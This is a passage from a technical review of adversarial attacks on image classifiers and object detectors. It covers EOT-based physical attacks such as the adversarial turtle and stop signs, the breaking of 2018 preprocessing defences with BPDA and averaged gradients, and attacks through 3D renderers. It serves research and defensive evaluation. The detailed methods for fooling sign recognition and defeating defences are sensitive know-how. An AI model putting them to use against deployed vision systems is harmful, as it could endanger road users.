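| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
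| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The last few ranges are very wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, a red value of 0.5 could come out of the simulated printer anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, before any change in lighting. The real printer also made large colour errors, which varied from one print to the next. The attacker didn't need to know what these errors were, because a texture that works across the whole range will also work for any error inside the range or close to it. For their eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues had taken the more exact approach of mapping the colours their printer could reproduce, but that helps only if the printer behaves the same way each time.

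The October version of the paper calls this model of the world a "crude, high-variance approximation". The high variance made the crudeness tolerable but required larger changes. The researchers predicted that a better printer, or a more accurate model of the one they had, would have let them use smaller changes.

A wider range of transformations tends to require a larger change, because the texture has to fool the classifier in more views at once and, as in the three-cell example, conflicts between views use up some of the change. According to Athalye and colleagues, an image that must survive rotations of up to 30° needs a smaller change than one that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and 3D objects generally need larger changes than flat images. Their published distances don't help much to quantify this. Both versions of the paper report an average of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per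 pixel for flat images, but one describes it as a distance in red, green and blue values and the other as a distance in LAB.

If a transform replaced every pixel with a random value, no change the attacker made to the image could reach the network, but the classifier would be useless. The question for later defences was whether milder random transforms could block attacks and leave the classifier working. Athalye and colleagues thought the existence of robust examples already showed that such defences were not secure.

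An EOT attack may also fail on views outside the chosen range. The turtle's range included every rotation, but the farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest. In December, Lu and colleagues noted this limit, describing the turtle as an object that fools a classifier from many angles "at a roughly fixed distance". A car approaching a sign covers a far wider range of distances, so the turtle result addressed only half of their original objection.

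Choosing the range gets harder when the attack affects the view. A robot that misreads an object will move differently, so its camera may see the object from positions the attacker had not planned for. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) runs short simulations of the robot throughout the attack so that the sampled views reflect how the texture changes its movements. It computes gradients with a separate differentiable renderer, as Chen and colleagues do in Tex3D. The 2026 attacks use more realistic simulators and target different systems, but they still optimise a texture over sampled views.

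### The Illinois group makes its own signs

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues published a paper testing object detectors on altered stop signs that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had recently made. The signs, some with a printed poster over the whole face and others with stickers, had fooled road-sign classifiers from a range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues ran the Evtimov group's images and videos of the signs through YOLO and through Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes likely to contain objects and then labels each box. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

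Their explanation was that Evtimov's group had cropped each photograph closely around the sign and resized it to 32 pixels square before classifying it. This removed most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern reached the network in nearly the same form every time. A detector's boxes are much less precise, so the pattern may sit high in one box and low in the next. To fool a detector, a pattern would have to work despite these shifts as well as changes in distance and angle, and the paper stated that there was "currently no evidence that such patterns exist".

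Lu and colleagues also raised a more theoretical doubt. A pattern that fools a network over a range of distances and two angles must cause the same mistake across a three-dimensional family of images, and they questioned why the mistakes would line up so neatly. They accepted that training on many views of each object might produce this effect, but thought close cropping was the simpler explanation. For classifiers, the turtle is evidence against the cropping explanation. It was classified as a rifle from most sides, and cropping cannot undo the rotation of a solid object. The "revolver" and "holster" labels point towards training on many views instead. A network that has learned to recognise guns from many angles will plausibly respond to gun-like patterns from many angles too.

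In December three members of the group published their own method for attacking detectors. Lu and colleagues filmed 22 videos while moving towards stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's eight corners by hand in every frame and used them to map each point on a flat drawing of the sign to a pixel in the frame. For each training frame they computed the gradient of Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score, mapped it back onto the drawing, and averaged the results. They then changed every colour value in the drawing by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction of the averaged gradient's sign, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times.

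This is close to EOT, but it uses real video frames instead of a renderer and a fixed set of views instead of fresh random ones. A parallel experiment on a face detector shows the risk of using a fixed set. With a small perturbation, the detector missed the face in all 60 training frames but still found it in 16 of 20 test frames. With a large perturbation, it found the face in only one of the 20 test frames. A small perturbation could exploit the particular training frames, but only a large one carried over to new views.

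The researchers saw the same trend when they pasted the stop signs into video digitally. Faster R-CNN had found the real sign in all 110 frames, but it found the first two altered signs in only 1 and 10 of them. It missed a third sign, with a much more extreme pattern, in 39 of 40 frames. The researchers also tried halving the resolution and restoring it, and smoothing away fine detail. Either treatment restored detection in all ten cases where they had optimised the perturbation for a single image. Neither raised the detection rate above 17% for the signs optimised over many views. The researchers suspected that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any processing disturbs, while large ones work as patterns that the network recognises.

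Printing the signs and driving past them gave much weaker results. Faster R-CNN detected the first printed sign in 65% of frames, compared with 58% for a real sign nearby, and the second in 43%, compared with 48%. Only the extreme pattern clearly reduced detection, to 37% of frames compared with 74% for the real sign. These comparisons probably understate the attack's effect, because the altered signs were 30 inches across and the real ones 20, which made the real ones harder to detect from a distance.

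Even the extreme sign fooled the detector only in some surroundings. Against trees, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. Against the sky at close range, it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames and the real one in 45 of 51. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the trees might explain part of the attack's success. In October they had predicted that a pattern that fools a detector in the right circumstances was more likely to exist than one that works in general, and their sign was consistent with this. They suggested that the imprecise boxes act as a natural defence, and that a better model of viewing conditions might narrow the gap between digital and physical results.

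Four months later, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT itself to Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. They objected that the December sign was heavily altered and had so little contrast with its background that even a person would struggle to see it. Their attack changed only the red part of the sign and left the white lettering alone. At each step they pasted the sign into random scenes at random sizes, positions and rotations. The stage of the detector that discards overlapping boxes has no useful derivative, so they ran it forwards, treated the surviving boxes as fixed, and differentiated through the rest of the detector.

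Chen and colleagues then drove towards each printed sign from about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign beside it. Over three drives and 1,217 frames, the detector found the real sign every time and recognised an altered one once. This is much stronger evidence than the December tests, because the real sign shows that the detector was working at every distance. The altered signs were still conspicuous, and the researchers thought a person would probably notice the changes but still recognise the sign. Fainter versions did badly in indoor tests. The one meant to be detected as a person succeeded from 13% of camera positions, compared with 87% for the stronger version. All three stronger signs failed at the steepest angle, which was outside the range the researchers had simulated.

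An attacker also had to know which detector they were attacking. When Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the indoor photographs of one sign, six of them detected a stop sign in all 15. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes transfer between models as the most critical obstacle to practical attacks, now that better differentiable renderers have largely solved the problem of keeping attacks effective under physical conditions.

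*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems in real cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker hiding a stop sign from such a system has to fool it in nearly every frame, and the one frame in which Faster R-CNN recognised an altered sign might have been enough for a system with this memory to stop the car.

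## 2018: preprocessing defences broken by approximate and averaged gradients

The turtle and stop sign experiments dealt with transforms that the physical world imposes on an attacker. During 2017 other researchers began adding transforms on purpose, using software that processes every image before it reaches the classifier. This appealed to them because it could protect an existing network, often without retraining. Several such defences appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and their test results suggested that they withstood strong gradient attacks. In February 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that most of those attacks had failed for technical reasons, and that better-designed ones succeeded.

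### Transforms that are hard to differentiate

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, compared five transforms on ImageNet photographs, three of them familiar. Cropping took 30 random 90×90-pixel pieces from each 224×224-pixel picture, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions. Bit-depth reduction rounded every colour value to one of eight levels. JPEG compression used a quality setting of 75 out of 100.

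The other two transforms rebuild the picture. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for a picture that roughly matches them while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. This removes much of an adversarial perturbation, which consists largely of such small differences. Image quilting replaces every pixel by covering the picture with patches 5 pixels square, taken from a database of a million patches of clean photographs. At each position, the program finds the ten patches closest to that part of the input image, picks one at random, and hides the seams. The attacker can therefore still influence which patches the program picks.

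Guo and colleagues thought quilting and total variance minimisation were strong defences for two reasons. Both are hard to differentiate, since quilting selects items from a list and total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem. Both are also random, so an attacker needs a change that works for a whole distribution of outputs. They considered a median filter a weak defence because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They also thought adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, had a disadvantage because the resulting network is still differentiable and so open to ordinary gradient attacks.

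Their main tests used a gray-box attacker, who did not know about the transform. The undefended network classified 76% of clean images correctly and almost none under attack. Cropping raised accuracy under attack to between 40% and 60%, and the two rebuilding methods raised it to between 30% and 40%. A network retrained on quilted images withstood 80% to 90% of attacks computed on the original network. Against new attacks computed on the retrained networks, the best defences still classified up to half the images correctly.

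The attacker did not optimise through the transform in any of these experiments. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed to circumvent their defences to future work, so they only predicted that non-differentiability and randomness would make such attacks difficult.

### 12,528 ways to place a picture

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a picture 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black background 331 pixels square. Both steps are differentiable, but there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and the attacker does not know which one the system will use. The defence reduced accuracy on unattacked images only slightly. Inception v3 still classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, having classified all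 of them correctly without the defence.

The method, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 defences in a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference. The contest averaged each defence's results over 156 attacks, so one attack that fooled the defence every time would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point, even though a real attacker would use that attack.

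Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and optimised a perturbation for either one fixed placement of the picture or 21 at once. Two of the three attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, were iterative. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the nearest decision boundary by a flat surface, while Carlini-Wagner minimises the size of the change together with a term that rewards misclassification. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy with the defence in place.

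| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | One placement | 21 placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10 levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The strongest attack, they wrote, would consider all 12,528 patterns, but this was "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never converge. Their own results gave some reason to doubt this, since going from one pattern to 21 cut accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack by about a third, and nothing suggested that using more patterns would not cut it further.

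In a smaller experiment, they allowed only four padding positions, optimised the attack over three, and tested it on the fourth. Inception v3 still classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly, which they took as evidence that even one pixel of padding helps. But an attacker who knows there are four positions would have no reason to optimise over only three.

### Cleaning images with generative models

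Two other defences tried purification, which means replacing a suspicious picture with a similar one that looks more like ordinary data. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that adversarial examples lie in regions where natural images are very rare, so the classifier has seen hardly any training data there. They tested this with PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each colour value given the pixels above it and to its left. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for the whole picture, which was generally much lower for attacked pictures than for clean ones.

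PixelDefend uses the same network to repair the picture. It goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within a set distance. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that distance was 16 brightness levels. PixelDefend lowered a standard network's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%, but raised its accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack that changed each value by at most 8 levels. The best combination with adversarial training reached 70% under that limit.

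Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. If the generator has learned to draw only normal digits, the picture it returns should be a normal digit too. On MNIST, a fast gradient sign attack with a large budget of 0.3 cut one undefended network to 21.7%, but with Defense-GAN the network kept 98.8%.

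Both groups had considered an attacker who differentiates through the whole system, but thought the calculation would be too long for the attack to work. Song and colleagues wrote out their purification step as one very deep network and attacked it. The gradients vanished, and the attack took about 10 hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged. Song and colleagues also argued that the purifier and classifier would rarely share a weakness because they were trained separately. Samangouei and colleagues attacked an unrolled version of their search and found that almost every digit was still classified correctly. Giving the attacker the random starting points made little difference, which suggests that the long calculation was stopping the attack, not the randomness.

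### Three ways for a gradient to fail

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named three kinds of obfuscated gradient. *Shattered* gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the system picks a patch from a list or divides by something close to zero. *Stochastic* gradients are random, and *vanishing or exploding* gradients come from very long calculations. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than a billionth of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 200 million times.

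"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used EOT, the averaging method used to make the adversarial turtle, against defences that relied on randomness. For shattered gradients, it introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For long calculations, it sometimes used BPDA to skip the calculation and sometimes rewrote the problem so that the attacker searches over a different variable.

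### Running the real transform forwards and a stand-in backwards

Most purifying transforms are meant to return a picture close to the one they received, so t(x) ≈ x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, and BPDA in its simplest form uses this as the derivative of t. The attacker runs the real transform, computes the network's gradient at its output, and applies that gradient directly to the original image:

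∇ₓL ≈ ∇ᵤL, evaluated at u = t(x)

For example, if a system rounds pixel values to the nearest quarter, the network receives a pixel of 0.47 as 0.5, and the true derivative of the rounding is zero. Suppose the loss would rise if the network's input rose above 0.5. An attacker who replaces rounding with the identity function when calculating the gradient gets a positive gradient and raises the pixel by 0.05, to 0.52. The network still receives 0.5 after this step and after the next two, to 0.57 and 0.62. The fourth step takes the pixel to 0.67, past the rounding boundary at 0.625, and the network receives 0.75.

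The stand-in predicted three small increases that did not occur, then underestimated the fourth. Over the whole run, though, it predicted a rise of 0.20 in the network's input, close to the actual rise of 0.25.

The identity approximates rounding poorly for a single pixel but well on average across a whole photograph, because the errors tend to cancel. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel can cross a rounding boundary only if it starts within 0.031 of it. If pixel values are spread evenly, about one in eight will be that close on the side the attacker needs. Those pixels change by 0.25 and the rest don't change, so the average change is about 0.031, the same as it would be without rounding.

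BPDA still fails when no adversarial examples exist, for example when the perturbation budget is too small for any pixel to reach a rounding boundary.

Some transforms need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, another of the ICLR defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The network receives ten numbers for every one in the picture, so the identity does not fit. Athalye and colleagues replaced each on-off switch with a ramp that begins to rise at the same threshold. In general, for any step t with no useful derivative, the attacker chooses a differentiable function s that behaves roughly like t, and uses the Jacobian of s in the chain rule:

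∇ₓL ≈ Jₛ(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL, again evaluated at u = t(x)

The attacker substitutes the stand-in s only in the backward pass. If s is the identity, using it in both directions amounts to attacking the undefended network. In the rounding example, such an attack might stop at 0.57 because the undefended network already gives the wrong answer there, although the real system still receives 0.5. By running the real transform forwards, the attacker can check whether the image works yet and compute the gradient at the picture the network will receive. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA often takes more steps, because each one follows a slightly wrong gradient.

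### Results against each defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that were claimed to resist a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the table shows the five of these that alter the classifier's input.

| Defence | Images | Tools | Accuracy under the defenders' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
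| Guo and colleagues, best transforms | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 92% to 99% | 55% |

The rows are not comparable because the datasets and the limits on the size of the change differ. For each defence except Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues kept to the kind and size of change that the defenders had claimed to resist. Defense-GAN's developers had tested it against the Carlini-Wagner attack without a fixed limit. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the original results before attacking, shared their findings with the defenders, and published their code.

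Athalye and colleagues chose their attack on each of Guo and colleagues' five transforms according to whether the transform was random, hard to differentiate, or both. They broke cropping with EOT alone, which averages gradients over random draws of the transform. They broke bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the transform when computing gradients. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and hard to differentiate, so they combined the two methods. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and every targeted attack succeeded.

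The identity approximation works well for quilting, even though quilting replaces every pixel. This is probably because the program picks patches that resemble the originals, so when the attacker changes a patch, its replacement tends to change in the same direction. If the replacements were unrelated to the input, the approximation would fail, but the classifier would also be unable to recognise the image.

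Against random resizing and padding, EOT draws a new sample from the 12,528 possible patterns at every step, so the attacker does not need to consider them all at once. The number of patterns matters much less than how differently the network responds to them. Xie and colleagues had used 21 fixed placements, and their perturbation overfitted to those 21, the same problem Lu and colleagues had with their 60 frames of a face. With fresh draws, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label on ten draws out of ten, and their budget of 0.031 was slightly smaller than the 10 brightness levels behind the figure of 32.8%. Researchers later found that averaging was often unnecessary against defences of this type.

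BPDA broke PixelDefend because it runs the purification forwards but never differentiates it, so no gradient has to pass intact through the long chain of calculations. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues reported for purification, a thousand steps of BPDA would take nearly five minutes per image, not much less than the six minutes their own failed attack took. They therefore had enough computing power to break the defence, but used it to compute a useless gradient. Athalye and colleagues did not test an exact replica of PixelDefend, since they used an improved version of PixelCNN for which a trained model was available. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a network with strong adversarial training made it no more robust than the adversarial training alone.

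Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoded pixels, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Defense-GAN, the partial exception

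Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if Defense-GAN worked perfectly. A perfect version would always return the closest picture that the generator can draw, so it would leave unchanged any picture that the generator had drawn itself. The attacker can therefore search among those pictures, by changing z instead of the pixels:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original digit x, and the second, which is small when the classifier makes a mistake, pushes towards misclassification. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This attack always found an adversarial digit, in under a minute, which contradicts the defence's premise that the generator can't draw them. However, restricting the attacker to the generator's pictures made the average change 1.46 times as large as the one needed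 to fool the undefended classifier.

These digits did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and, even when given a generated image, often settled on a different one. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the search as the identity, and succeeded on only 45% of digits. The remaining protection seems to have come from errors in the search, which were not designed as a defence.

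This result is weaker than the others, and in a conference talk Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN among the defences that others should try to break. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, describes a more powerful search over the generator's inputs. A later version of the paper uses this search to defeat Defense-GAN completely under the settings of the 2018 attack, but notes that those settings differed from the original Defense-GAN paper's in a few important ways. The original configuration may therefore have been somewhat stronger or weaker than these tests suggest. Its designers had argued for it mainly on small, simple images.

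### Warning signs

Several of the original papers reported results that should have raised suspicion. Athalye and colleagues listed five patterns that suggest an attack failed because of a bad gradient.

The first is a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same single step and then keep improving, so it should never do worse. In the tests of random resizing with 21 placements, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but 62.9% under the iterative Carlini-Wagner attack. Part of the difference may be that the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, while the one-step attack used its full budget. If so, the iterative attack was poorly suited to the test.

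A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is also suspicious, because a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. Images made for a different network cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. The Defense-GAN paper contains a similar case. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method left one classifier with 91% to 93% accuracy when computed on a substitute network, but 98.8% when given full access to the defence.

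An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed every time, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. The Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no fixed limit, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time.

Raising the limit on changes to an image should make an attack more successful, but DeepFool left PixelDefend with 80% accuracy whether the limit was 2, 8 or 16 brightness levels. DeepFool stops as soon as it fools its target classifier, which here was the one without the purifier, so it did not need the higher limits. The constant accuracy is therefore weak evidence of PixelDefend's strength.

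The last sign is that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If 100,000 random points within the budget include one that fools the classifier, a working gradient attack should have found one too.

Because all these signs depend on comparing attacks, a useful check is an attack that needs no gradient from the system. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, uses a method called SPSA. SPSA shifts every pixel of the image up or down at random by a fixed amount δ, then shifts every pixel of the original image the opposite way, and compares the two losses. Each comparison takes only two evaluations, regardless of the number of pixels, but a single comparison gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, so SPSA averages many of them.

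The size of δ matters when the system rounds. For the pixel at 0.47, with a δ of 0.01, SPSA compares 0.46 with 0.48, which both round to 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. With a δ of 0.2, it compares 0.27 with 0.67, which round to 0.25 and 0.75, so the estimated slope is 1.25. SPSA can find a direction where ordinary differentiation finds none if δ is large enough to cross a rounding boundary.

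Passing these checks does not prove that a defence works, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and had already been through all the tests on the list. Guo and colleagues had considered adversarial training weaker because attackers could differentiate the network. In this comparison, the defence with usable gradients held up best, and its accuracy figure was believable because attacks could use those gradients.

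### How much the attacker should know

After seeing the attack on quilting, the defence's designers replied that quilting may be stronger when the attacker does not fully know the quilting process. Athalye and colleagues recorded this in a footnote without disputing it. Their attack used the same patches and settings as the defender, and a gradient computed with one set of patches might be less useful against a defence that uses another set.

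Whether this makes the defence work depends on what the defender can realistically hide. A patch database may count as the small, replaceable secret that Carlini and colleagues allow, since the defender could replace it by drawing another million patches. But Guo and colleagues drew theirs at random from ImageNet's public training images, so an attacker could build many similar databases and average over them, much as EOT averages over random draws. It would take an experiment to find out whether perturbations made this way also work against the hidden database.

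*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a compromise, the "translucent-box" attacker, who knows a defence's whole process, including how the defender trained it, but not the resulting parameters. The paper argues that defences against such an attacker are valuable until someone achieves full white-box security. It gives little weight to tests in which the attacker does not know the defence exists.

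*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, a short 2018 note by Athalye and Carlini, examined two preprocessing defences from that year's main computer-vision conference. One, Pixel Deflection, randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The other was a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. Its designers acknowledged that their "white-box" attackers were unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had originally defined such an attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences failed even against it. Athalye and Carlini also dismissed tests against it, arguing that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

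With changes of at most 4 brightness levels, they reduced both defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. Breaking Pixel Deflection required BPDA. The targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the image received the chosen label on at least nine of ten random draws. The noise-removing network was differentiable and not random, so they ran ordinary PGD through it and the classifier together, much as Gu and Rigazio had done with their autoencoder in 2014.

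## From late 2017: attacks on shape, lighting and viewpoint through 3D renderers

Athalye and colleagues changed only the turtle's colours, which a renderer turns into pixels by simple mixing. An attacker may prefer to reshape the shell, move a lamp or tip the turtle onto its side, since none of these leaves a strange pattern for a person to notice. But the image does not depend linearly on these changes, and it can change abruptly where one surface hides another. From late 2017, several groups tested whether this complexity makes attacks harder.

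### Why a moving edge has no useful derivative

Most 3D programs store an object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles joined at their corners. To colour a pixel, a renderer finds the nearest triangle there, then calculates a colour from the triangle's material, its orientation and the lighting. In their survey *Differentiable Rendering*, Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) explain that the colour calculation is differentiable but the choice of triangle is not, because the renderer picks one triangle from a list.

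Suppose a white box stands in front of a black wall, and the renderer gives each pixel the colour at its centre. The box's right edge is at position p, measured in pixels, and one pixel has its centre at 5.5. That pixel is black while p is below 5.5 and white once p passes it. At p = 5, a tiny movement of the box leaves the pixel black, so the derivative is zero, even though moving the box slightly more than half a pixel to the right would turn it white. An attacker who wants the pixel to be white can't tell from this derivative which way to move the box. Rounding causes the same problem, but here the jumps occur only along edges, and the rest of the picture still has a usable gradient.

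One remedy is to blur the edge. The renderer Soft Rasterizer lets every triangle near a pixel contribute to its colour, with a weight that falls off with distance. In the box example, the pixel's brightness could be 1/(1 + e^(−(p − 5.5)/σ)), where σ sets the amount of blur. With σ = 0.5 and p = 5, the brightness is 0.27 and rises by 0.39 per pixel of movement. With σ = 0.05, the slope is below 0.001. More blur gives the attacker a better gradient, but the rendered picture looks less like the one the real system will receive. Soft Rasterizer handles depth similarly, so a hidden triangle also contributes a little and the attacker can use the gradient to bring it forward.

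Other renderers keep the image sharp and use an approximate derivative in the backward pass, much as BPDA does for preprocessing. OpenDR estimates this derivative by comparing neighbouring pixels. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer also uses the attacker's loss. If turning a pixel white would improve the loss, the gradient pulls the white edge towards that pixel. Neither derivative is exact, but an attack only needs one that points in a direction that improves the loss.

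An exact derivative exists if each pixel records the average light over a small square, roughly as a camera's pixel does. At p = 5.3 the box covers 30% of the pixel that spans 5 to 6, and that share grows steadily as the box moves. Some renderers estimate this growth by sampling points along the edges of objects. Kato and colleagues describe this method as slow and its gradient estimates as highly variable, because the program has to find every edge and take many samples.

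### Many numbers to change, or only a few

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) compared an attacker who controls the scene with one who controls the pixels. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 to recognise rendered objects from 55 categories, then attacked 233 pictures that both classified correctly. Their differentiable renderer, itself a neural network, let the attacker change the lighting, the material and the surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each point). The camera and the object stayed fixed, so the attack avoided the problem of moving edges. No pixel could change by more than 18 brightness levels.

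The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded. The size of the change is a root-mean-square average over the rendered picture, in thousandths of the full brightness range.

| What the attacker changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: size | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
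| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

So an attacker who controlled the whole scene did nearly as well as one who controlled the pixels, but had to make changes about three times as large. Most of that success came from the normals. They had two numbers for every pixel, about 400,000 in all, and each number affected only a tiny part of the picture. This made the normals nearly as flexible as pixels, and perhaps too flexible, since normals adjusted independently may not correspond to any possible shape.

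Pixel attacks get most of their power from choosing separately whether to raise or lower each value. Changing a lamp or a material alters many pixels together, so it loses most of this advantage. If a lamp brightens every value by the same amount and the signs of the network's weights are random, nearly all its effects cancel. Real networks respond to lighting in systematic ways, so changing a lamp can have a larger effect than this.

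Zeng and colleagues then replaced the differentiable renderer with Blender, an ordinary 3D program that provides no gradients. They now let the attacker change 14 numbers: five for lighting and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. They estimated derivatives by finite differences, nudging each number up and down and comparing the results. This attack succeeded on 14 of 102 pictures for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while pixel attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 99 and 102.

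The attack was more likely limited by having only 14 numbers to change and having to keep the picture looking almost the same than by the missing gradients. The attacker can estimate the slope for all 14 numbers from 28 renderings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger optimiser would probably find more adversarial scenes.

They also suggested re-rendering as a defence. They took pixel attacks on AlexNet and searched for a 3D scene that would reproduce each attacked picture, but the search could not match the perturbation. The re-rendered picture kept the wrong label in only 8 cases and regained the right one in the vast majority. However, those attacks did not account for re-rendering. An attacker who did could start from one of the adversarial scenes in the table's last row, which the renderer can draw. A perfect re-rendering would reproduce that scene along with its wrong label,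 just as a perfect Defense-GAN would leave the attacker's generated digits unchanged.

### Exact derivatives for light and shape

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, objected that a renderer learned from examples copies their style and is slow to attack through. They instead wrote down the physics and differentiated it by hand. To keep the formulas manageable, they assumed that surfaces are matte, lamps are far away, and light does not bounce between objects. They described the lighting with 147 numbers using spherical harmonics, which build a pattern of light on a sphere from a few smooth basic patterns. This kept the lighting fairly natural, since sharp spots of light would need many more numbers.

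For shape, they differentiated the pixel colours with respect to the normals, and the normals with respect to the corners of the triangles. They ignored changes in which surface is visible, reasoning that these do not matter when a corner moves infinitesimally. The gradient therefore accounts for the shading of a surface but not the movement of its outline, so it suits small dents better than large changes of form. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps and finished in a few seconds, compared with the 12 minutes that Zeng and colleagues reported.

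Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier. Changing only the lighting made it output "miniskirt" or "water tower", and small changes to the surface of a turtle made it output "assault rifle". They also reshaped a jaguar so that the network classified it as a cat from one side and a dog from the other. When they restricted the lighting to realistic skies, which they modeled with three numbers, adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find.

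Lighting attacks carried over to new viewpoints much better than shape attacks. Liu and colleagues took 500 views that the network classified correctly, optimised over a few of them, and tested on all 500. Lighting optimised for one view fooled the network in 29.4% of the views, and lighting optimised for five fooled it in 64.2%. The figures for shape were 0.6% and 3.6%. This is probably because a change in lighting affects every side of the object, while a dent has no effect once it is out of sight. But five views is a very small sample for an object that can face any direction, and the turtle attack had averaged over 40 views at every step and kept replacing them.

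Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied shape in more detail in *MeshAdv*. They used models of seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas, in a single plain colour so that no pattern could hide the attack. The gradients came from the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. A penalty kept the surface smooth by making neighbouring corners of the mesh move in similar directions. For 72 renderings of each kind of object, they tried to make two ImageNet classifiers output each of the six other labels.

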